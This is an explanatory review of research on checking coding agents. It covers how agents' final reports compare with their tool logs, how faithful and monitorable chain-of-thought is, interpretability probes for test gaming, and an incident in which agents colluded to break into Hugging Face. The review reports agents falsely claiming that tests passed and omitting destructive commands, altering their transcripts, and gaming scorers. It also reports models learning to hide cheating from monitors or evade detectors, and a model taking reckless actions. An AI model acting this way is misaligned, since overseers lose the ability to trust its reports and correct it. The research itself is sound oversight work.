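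The third line has two errors. It covers more tests than the agent ran, and it applies a result from an earlier version of the code to the final one. Yang and colleagues would class the second error as misattributed evidence. The tests may well pass on the final code, but the log doesn't show that they do. If call 11 had changed only a comment, the earlier result would still be good evidence, so the checker has to read the edit as well as check its position in the log.

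Under the rule that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe for denials like the second line, the log supports the claim only if no call touches the named file. The agent had read `auth_config.toml`, so a simple program applying the rule literally would reject a true claim.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, used a coarser check that needs no language model. He ran fourteen configurations on six small coding scenarios, three times each. Three of the configurations were commercial products (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), and the rest were models in the OpenCode harness. His software compared each final message with the log of commands and flagged claims that tests passed when the agent had run none, destructive commands that the agent never mentioned, and edits followed by almost no report.

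It flagged Gemini CLI in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most configurations had none. Only the first of the three is a false claim, and the published totals combine it with the other two, which are omissions. With so few runs, the difference between the two products could easily be due to chance. A configuration with no flags in 18 runs could still behave this way about 15% of the time.

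Parikh also had a user insist on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, and Claude Code did so in none of its six. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed to mention the contradiction in half of its replies in Gemini CLI and in all of them in OpenCode, so the harness may affect what an agent discloses. A developer would probably want to know about these omissions, but a count of unmentioned tool calls can't distinguish them from harmless ones.

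### Asking the same questions of the report and the record

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured what agents' reports omit by testing what a reader can learn from them. In their study, CTXGAP, agents worked on 37 real issues from Python projects. Each agent had to investigate the issue, fix it, run tests and report, and then assess the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record of the session and turned them into questions. The same model answered each question from different material, and a separate grading step scored the answers.

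| Material available to the reader | Average length in characters | Score on 4,799 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record, including reasoning text | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 40.7 percentage points. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could have supplied most of the missing facts. For the 30 tasks that the agents had verifiably fixed, the gap at the last stage was still 34.8 points.

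In one task on the web framework Django, the agent found that its change could cause a server error in some projects when a user changed their password and then returned on another device. None of its reports mentioned this condition.

Xu and colleagues used HY4-preview as the model in their main tests. They ran it on 12 tasks in three harnesses, and the gap was 40.7 points in Claude Code, 39.0 in Pi and 49.0 in DSH. Replacing it with DeepSeek-v4-flash in DSH made almost no difference. They did not test Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the Claude Code result is for the harness running HY4-preview, not a Claude model.

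The questions came from the full record, which gives it an advantage. Some also required exact names and commands that few developers would need. But the gap was still 36.1 points on 125 questions that two language models both labelled as relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the missing facts would have changed the supervisor's next instruction to the agent. A language model played the supervisor and wrote the instruction from the reports. The instruction changed in 71.8% of cases when the researchers added a fact that the reports had not conveyed, and in 52.5% when they added a fact that the supervisor could already have known. The second figure is a baseline for changes with other causes, so only the difference of about 19 points suggests an effect of the new information. Even that effect is uncertain, because only one of seven new instructions that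 the researchers inspected explicitly addressed the added fact.

### How much a summary can leave out

A report that described all 59 actions of a typical session would be about as long as the log, and few developers would read it, so most omissions are necessary. For example, a developer reviewing the login repair does not need to know that the agent opened `fake_clock.py`.

Length doesn't explain all of the gap. Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at about the same length, and the reader's score rose from 67.2% to 75.5% on the sessions tested. Two human annotators estimated that more than half of the gap came from facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail to answer the question. Adding another brief mention of these facts, without more detail, did not improve the scores.

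A scoring system that penalised only false claims would encourage agents to report less. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators also mark down reports that hedge everything or withdraw a claim that was partly right. They want agents that claim success to state which version the claim applies to, the conditions of the check, and what they haven't verified.

For the reordered login session, such a report could be short: "I changed `session.py` and `client.py` so that login tokens refresh before they expire. `test_login.py` passed before I edited `client.py`, and I haven't rerun it. I haven't run the full test suite." This report mentions three of the 12 calls and omits the other 75%. Listing the six files the agent read would reduce the omission to 25% but do little to help the developer decide whether to accept the change.

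## How far an agent's written reasoning explains its actions

An agent writes its reasoning before each action, so this text may reveal a plan while there is still time to stop it. The agent's closing message describes finished work. People claim that the reasoning text is faithful and that it is monitorable, and they often wrongly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the other. The text is faithful if it states what caused an action. Monitorability, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it, is "the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior". The monitor can be a person or another model.

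Unfaithful text can still be useful to a monitor. Suppose the agent in the login session can't get the test to pass and writes, "The test is out of date, so I'll change it to expect a rejection." The test isn't out of date, and the note doesn't mention the agent's real reason for changing it, which is that its training rewarded passing tests. But a developer who reads the note still knows that the agent is about to edit `test_login.py` and can stop it.

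### The hint experiment

Researchers can't usually observe what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with more models and somewhat different hints. His version has four steps:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. Say it picks B.
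2. It gets the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now picks D, Young counts the hint as having influenced it. He sets aside all other answers.
4. A classifier checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple ratio:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

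Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. People still quote these figures, but both models date from early 2025.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases on average, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted this rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed since 2025, and his classifier accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

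The type of hint also made a large difference.

| What the hint claims | Answers it changed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

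The models' reasoning acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. The lowest acknowledgement rate may be somewhat too low, because a few answers probably changed by chance. A sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. If chance also produced 186 changes in the first row, and the reasoning acknowledged none of them, the acknowledgement rate for the remaining answers would be about 50%.

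The choice of classifier can matter almost as much. The table uses Claude Sonnet 4's classifications of whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also ran a classifier that first searched for keywords and counted any match as an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement rate for the expert hint was 97.3% with this classifier, compared with 53.9% with Sonnet 4. If a model wrote, "The professor says D, but let me work it out myself", and then arrived at D, the keyword search could count that as an acknowledgement even though it failed Sonnet 4's stricter test. There are no human labels to show which classifier was more accurate.

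The gap between the two figures shows how monitorability differs from faithfulness. Almost all of the reasoning mentioned the expert, so a reader would at least have known to look for the expert's influence. But Young classified only the answers that changed. If models mention the expert just as often when they ignore the advice, a reader can't use the mention to decide which answers to distrust.

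These acknowledgements appeared much less often in the models' final answers than in their reasoning, so someone who reads only the answers misses most of them. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question also has little room for one.

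### Tasks that require written steps

A model can copy an answer planted in its prompt without writing out any reasoning. Coding tasks often need intermediate steps, which can lead the model to write out more of its work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests this idea on eleven models, replicating a 2025 study of Google's Gemini models by Emmons and colleagues.

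The experiment uses simple hints, which plant an answer in the prompt's metadata, and complex hints, which give the answer only as the result of a calculation, with A standing for 0, B for 1 and so on. For example, a complex hint might define the answer as the remainder when 17 × 23 is divided by 4. The product is 391 and the remainder is 3, so the hint points to D. A model that can't do this calculation internally has to write out the steps, where a reader can see them.

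Across the eleven models, the replication confirmed Emmons and colleagues' finding that reasoning remains monitorable when a model has to compute something to use the hint. For complex hints, a judge model checked only whether the reasoning performed the calculation. Reasoning could pass this check even if it contained no statement that the hint decided the answer, so the result is stronger evidence that reasoning is monitorable than that it is faithful.

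In the login session, the agent could decide to open `session.py` without writing a note first, but it would be harder for it to work out how a login token passes through six files without writing down some of its analysis. As models learn to do more without writing, their written reasoning shows less of the analysis behind their actions. OpenAI expects this to happen with larger models, which do more computation for each token of text they produce.

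### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's evaluations test monitors directly. There are 13 of them, with 24 environments in total, and they come in three kinds:

- *Intervention* evaluations change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can find the reason for the changed behaviour.
- *Process* evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used.
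- *Outcome-property* evaluations use a property that researchers can measure independently, such as whether an agent cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

OpenAI scores monitors with G-mean², which combines two rates:

G-mean² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72. One that flags every run scores 0, because it clears none of the honest ones.

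In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the reasoning text than with only the actions and final output. More time to think also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test for reasoning about pleasing the user.

Models that reasoned longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model at high reasoning effort could nearly match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power. The company calls the drawback of using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". A developer who lowers the effort setting to save time or money may also leave a monitor less reasoning to examine.

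OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. The monitor improved more when it could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question than when it saw only the reply. The company calls these results preliminary and warns that models may recognise its evaluations as tests and behave differently in real use.

### The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident

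The largest outside review of agents' raw reasoning followed an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for six days. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so the report paraphrases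 the others. METR states that the report mentions every important redaction.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning text, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, so they can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI's agents in general behave as these did.

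The agents' written reasoning often gave a motive that their actions alone would have left unclear. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could trick it. An investigator who saw only the break-in might have assumed that they wanted the answers. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway.

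The reasoning also helped to expose false entries in the tool-call record. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made the log differ from what happened. Investigators found small, obvious tests but couldn't rule out subtler cases. At least 20% of the agents expressed interest in altering their transcripts, or around 50% in a search with looser criteria. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it.

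These transcripts are better evidence for monitorability than for faithfulness. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had restricted access to it, so the investigators couldn't rerun it under changed conditions to test whether a stated motive affected what an agent did. METR reports the reasons the agents wrote down, but other causes could have produced the same actions.

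The transcripts were also difficult to read. Many were millions of tokens long, and some of the reasoning was in shorthand, such as "Main risk team wanted wait". The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

METR (2025) found that simple monitoring of models' reasoning could catch them cheating on its evaluations. METR also concluded that the models knew users wouldn't want this and cheated anyway.

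After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said publicly that it was examining its agents' reasoning, tool use and actions much more closely, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. In its incident report, OpenAI lists this monitoring among its planned improvements and claims that guardrails already used in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe had they been active.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that by September the company was monitoring the complete records, including the reasoning text, of its internal work with GPT-6 Astra and similar models. It had also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers used Astra with tools.

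The same document reports a simulated test on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but if the flags came from a monitor that reads reasoning text, some of the drop could instead be because Astra's text reveals less. OpenAI's other findings make this a real possibility.

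### Training pressure on reasoning

OpenAI tried penalising passages of reasoning that revealed bad behaviour during training. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

Suppose an automated grader rewards a coding agent when its code passes the tests. The agent sometimes cheats by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected value, and this plan appears in its written reasoning. The developer then adds a penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating. The agent can avoid the penalty by solving the task honestly or by cheating without mentioning it. If cheating is easier and the grader doesn't detect it in the code, cheating without mentioning it earns the full reward, and training reinforces it. The developer then loses the best evidence of the problem, because the reasoning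 no longer mentions cheating.

Some developers therefore do not show reasoning text to the graders that determine the training reward. METR reports that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this text, and suspects that this may be why the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not try to disguise their reasoning. Another possible explanation, according to METR, is that the agents had picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper or other background knowledge that scorers ignore reasoning.

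Training can still affect a model's written reasoning when graders never read it. A limit on reasoning length encourages the model to write less, and training can steer it away from lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards. Young cites a related result from Chen and colleagues, who trained models in settings that rewarded cheating. The models learned to cheat but mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

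OpenAI's measurements were more reassuring at first. In December 2025, it reported that monitorability had not materially declined during two of its large training runs and had risen in the early stages. It cautioned that two runs were little evidence and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

The risk that a model learns to hide cheating is greatest when the same training rewards the result of cheating and penalizes admitting it in the written reasoning. A separate training phase that rewarded only clear writing would carry less of this risk, because it wouldn't reward successful cheating.

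### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning text contains, and the text is less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI describes the decrease as "substantial" in the model card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability was lower at most output lengths, so shorter outputs don't fully explain the decrease.

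The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. The results concern what Astra can do under such instructions and don't establish that it hides anything in everyday coding. In OpenAI's broader alignment evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking reasoning. Even so, the test results make reasoning that shows no misconduct weaker evidence of good behaviour, and OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the text.

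OpenAI's overview doesn't identify the cause of the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model run its internal computation through the same layers repeatedly before it produces text. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until models did most of their reasoning outside the text. They were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

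### What remains in a summary

Young, OpenAI and METR all worked from full reasoning text, while customers of commercial coding agents usually get at most a summary. For comparison, OpenAI chose other companies' models that expose their full reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its results therefore don't show how well the summaries of a newer Claude model would work.

A summary of an agent's reasoning can leave out information. Suppose an agent alters tests in some sessions, its reasoning mentions the plan in 80% of them, and the summariser keeps 70% of those mentions. The developer would see a mention in 56% of those sessions. When there is no mention, the developer can't tell whether the agent never wrote one or the summariser dropped it. A low rate of mentions in summaries would therefore not show that the model's reasoning was unfaithful.

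METR's investigation offers indirect evidence about the kinds of errors a summariser might make. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it summarised. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. In another case, Sol reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. These cases show that a fluent summary can omit a fact that a monitor needs, but they don't give an error rate for vendors' summaries, because Sol's task was much larger than summarising a few paragraphs of reasoning.

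Developers can still find summaries useful. In the discussion under Cherny's post on Claude Code, several users described how the displayed reasoning helped them, which for the Claude 4 models was already a summary. One stopped the agent when its thinking went in the wrong direction. Another often noticed from the reasoning that he had left something out of his prompt. A third disagreed, having often seen Claude write "confusing off-track nonsense" and then take the correct action.

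One of the users had automated this kind of monitoring. His software scanned for words such as "pragmatic", which he had learned to associate with poor fixes, and sent the agent a correction whenever one appeared. Such a filter depends on the summariser's wording. If the vendor changed the summariser so that it wrote "practical" instead, the corrections would stop even if the agent behaved the same.

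Researchers could measure these losses on an open-weight model. They would run the hint experiment or a set of coding tasks, have a second model summarise the reasoning, and give one monitor the original and another the summary. The difference between the monitors' scores would measure how much the summary reduced monitorability. But for Claude Code or Codex, the result would depend on the vendor's own summariser, and only the vendor has the original text to compare with what its customers receive.

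## What interpretability tools can show and who can use them

Interpretability tools analyse a model's activations instead of what it writes about itself, so they may help when its reasoning text is hidden, shortened or misleading. But only the vendor has access to a commercial model's activations.

### What the tools read

At each of its layers, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector or hidden state. Laguna-XS.2, an open-weight model studied in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), has 40 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. If the login session took 20,000 tokens, this model would compute 800,000 vectors.

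A trace contains only text, but someone with the model's weights and the exact tokens can recover the activations by running the recorded session through the model again, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did. They point out that researchers can't do this for most public collections of agent traces because they don't have access to the model. Claude Code's readable log also lacks the full reasoning text, so even someone with Claude's weights couldn't use it to replay a session exactly.

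Tool calls can't replace this information, because an agent can open `fake_clock.py` out of either suspicion or habit. The activations just before the call might differ between the two cases, but a researcher needs a method for interpreting the raw numbers to understand how.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one property in an activation vector. Suppose a researcher wants to detect when an agent is about to tamper with a test:

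1. The researcher collects many sessions and labels each edit as tampering or not.
2. For each edit, the researcher saves the activation vector *h* from one layer, for example at the last token before the edit.
3. A program finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the following formula give values near 1 for tampering and near 0 for other edits.
4. The researcher tests the probe on tasks that played no part in its training.

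p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For example, with two-dimensional vectors, if *h* is (2, −1), *w* is (1, 0.5) and *b* is −0.5, then w·h is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and adding *b* gives 1. The sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the probe's estimated probability of tampering is about 73%.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

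A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have detected something other than the intended property. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that trace length, answer format and problem difficulty all predict whether an answer is right, so a probe could score well by detecting any of them. It therefore compares failures after controlling for such variables.

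### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns without labels. It is a small network with an encoder, which converts an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original vector from them. *SAGE* (2025) gives the standard form:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_pre) + bₑ)

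x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b*. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The loss is the reconstruction error plus the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. The second term pushes most features to zero. If λ is 0.1, a reconstruction with an error of 0.2 and feature values that add up to 3 has a loss of 0.5. A more exact reconstruction, with an error of 0.05 and feature values that add up to 10, has a loss of 1.05, so training favours the less exact one.

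Researchers then look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it, for example, "security bypass". The name is an interpretation, and other passages may activate the same feature for a different reason. Some concepts may have no clear feature of their own.

### Interventions

To find out whether an activation affects behaviour, researchers change it while the model is running. For example, a researcher with an open-weight coding agent might ask whether an internal signal for "this is a test" makes the agent review its changes more often:

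1. The researcher records activations on known evaluations and on ordinary requests, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction that separates the two.
2. The agent repeats a set of coding tasks without any change.
3. It repeats them while the software subtracts a multiple of the direction from its activations.
4. It repeats them again with a random direction of the same size, because any disturbance might change its behaviour.

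If the agent reviews its changes less often in step 3 but not in step 4, the direction probably affects the behaviour. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies probes and steering to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

Patching, another kind of intervention, copies an activation from one run into another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes hidden states from runs where a model reasoned step by step and inserts them into runs where it answered directly. On average, 17% of these states recovered the right answer for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is causal evidence that some hidden states carry information the model can use to solve the task. The researchers then trained probes to predict which patches would work.

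### Descriptions in plain language

Some newer tools translate a model's activations into sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, such as whether a model is planning to edit a test. An oracle is typically a copy of the model under study that has been trained further and receives activation vectors at reserved places in its prompt. The oracles matched or exceeded other interpretability methods on benchmarks for auditing models.

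An oracle's answer can sound certain when it is wrong. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. The oracles had to find a secret word that a model had learned in training but never wrote. They did best when the researchers listed the possible words and had the oracle score each one. A developer investigating an unexpected edit often couldn't write such a list. An oracle's failure to mention a concept also doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that miss particular concepts after further training.

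*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models that doesn't need questions with known answers. The verbaliser turns an activation vector into a short text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

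Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the training objective doesn't require the description to make sense. The researchers keep the descriptions readable by first training both models on text summaries and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far. The descriptions still contain false claims about the text the model was processing, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such claims doesn't fall with training. For example, an NLA might name a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. On the login session, it might correctly describe a suspicion about the clock but name a file that doesn't exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for broad themes and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

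They also tested whether a description captured something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the NLA's description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. Strong enough steering changed the rhyme about half the time. This shows that the representation influences the output, though not reliably enough to treat every description as an explanation.

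### Detecting test gaming

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison on coding. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to make the tests for programming problems pass by any means. The model could edit the tests in some sessions. In others the tests were read-only, but it could still cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 labelled the results using the final files and what happened when they ran.

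The researchers trained their detectors on 133,009 sessions and tested them on 40,552 sessions with new problems. They calculated the AUC separately for each problem, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognising problems that invite cheating.

| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to look for cheating | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
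| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and file features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Activations clearly outperformed the prompted reader when the model could edit the tests, but the two were about equal when it couldn't. Overall, activations had almost no advantage over simple features of the files. The comparison can't show that activations would outperform a strong reader, because a strong reader's judgements were used as the correct answers. A human who audited 305 sessions with help from a language model agreed with 97% of the labels.

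The activation detector has the practical advantage of working before the model has finished writing. With 75% of the final response written, its AUC was 0.949. It added about 3 milliseconds and required no extra run of the model, while the prompted reader took about 36 milliseconds. However, the sessions had at most three responses of up to 600 tokens each, making them much shorter than many sessions with commercial agents.

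The choice of labels mattered more than the choice of detector. When Jiang and colleagues labelled only successful cheating as positive, the same activation method scored 0.650 at recognising all cheating attempts where tests were editable. It scored 0.981 when they also labelled failed attempts as positive. An agent that weakens one test while another still fails has attempted to cheat, but a detector trained with only successes labelled as positive learns to classify that attempt as not cheating.

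Training can also teach a model to evade a detector. Jiang and colleagues used several detectors as penalties while training Qwen3-8B further. A detector based on word frequencies stopped working as the model changed the wording of its code, with the detector's AUC falling from 0.96 to 0.14. Strong penalties based on activations reduced cheating from 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests to 1–5%, and those detectors remained accurate. But a penalty based on the simple file features also still worked after 240 training steps, so the experiments don't establish that only activation-based detectors resist evasion. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks on the detector.

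*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features to detect reward hacking. Signs of it often appeared in the activations before they appeared in the final output. According to Jiang and colleagues, the paper's labels record whether a session came from a model trained to cheat or from a control model. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise the model rather than cheating.

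### Predicting failure

A monitor that predicted failure early could stop an agent before it wasted an hour on a bad approach. Many published predictors seem accurate, but perhaps only because they identify difficult tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of an agent that attempted two tasks from the Django project ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUC is 0.50 because all ten runs get the same score.

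To remove this advantage, the researchers compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each made ten attempts at the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The researchers trained probes on activations after one, three, five and ten turns. The average AUC within a task was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, barely better than guessing.

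Probes could still identify the project almost perfectly from the activations and estimate how long the conversation had become. But across different tasks, a baseline that used only measures of length beat the best activation probe at every checkpoint. Tools that relied on the visible record were no better at distinguishing runs of the same task. Variants of one released monitor scored 0.49 to 0.52 after one step.

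The Laguna experiment was large enough to rule out an early signal with an AUC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker one. In simulations with Laguna's recorded runs, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines how to find the step where a failed run went wrong. A model reads the finished transcript, and a probe scores the model's activation at the end of each step. Only one step in each transcript has a positive label, so the researchers give that step extra weight in training.

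### Rare faults and false alarms

Faulty steps are usually rare, which makes even a good probe produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are faulty. A probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 10,000 steps:

- 100 steps are faulty, and the probe flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 steps are sound, and the probe flags 198 of them.
- Of the 288 alarms, 90 are right, or about 31%.

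A session with 59 actions, the median in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, would produce a little over one false alarm on average. A developer might accept this if an alarm only prompted a quick look at the log. If every alarm stopped the agent, the probe would often interrupt sound work.

The same arithmetic applies to the combined detector in *HackTrace*, which caught 99% of cheating sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. About 20% of the test sessions contained cheating, so around 96% of its alarms would be correct. If only 1% of sessions contained cheating and both rates stayed the same, only half its alarms would be correct. The AUC would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common cheating is.

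### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Vendors can apply these tools to commercial models before release. Anthropic describes some of its results in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to the third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the card for Claude Mythos Preview covers a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features included "unsafe/risky code patterns" and "avoiding suspicion".

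Anthropic used such features to search records from Mythos Preview's training. *Section 4b*, another summary of that card, explains that software flagged transcripts with unusually high feature activations, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This helps investigators decide which transcripts to read. A strongly active feature doesn't prove that the concept it is named after caused the behaviour.

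Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its system card for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware of crossing a line while doing so. This matters to developers because it suggests that the problem isn't simply a failure to recognise the boundary. But finding a representation of wrongdoing during an action doesn't show whether it influenced the action, which other parts of the computation may have determined.

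Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and found that this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, according to the system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The effects on other evaluations were limited. This is causal evidence that the representations affected behaviour in the tests, but there are two possible explanations. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, or it may recognise misuse in general partly by recognising contrived requests. In the second case, the same safeguard would also work outside tests.

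NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this indirectly. They found that the NLAs indicated such suspicions more often on evaluations than on real use, and less often after they made the evaluations more realistic. Both results fit their interpretation, though making a prompt more realistic can change other things about it too.

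monkfrom.earth relays figures from Anthropic's NLA work for coding tasks. Claude showed signs of test awareness on 26% of SWE-bench problems and in less than 1% of real use of the chat website claude.ai. The gap overstates what is known about coding, because SWE-bench problems differ from ordinary chats in subject and form as well as in being tests. A comparison with real Claude Code sessions would be more informative.

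NLAs also helped Anthropic find a fault in its training data that it could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to an English prompt. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Investigators then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated responses.

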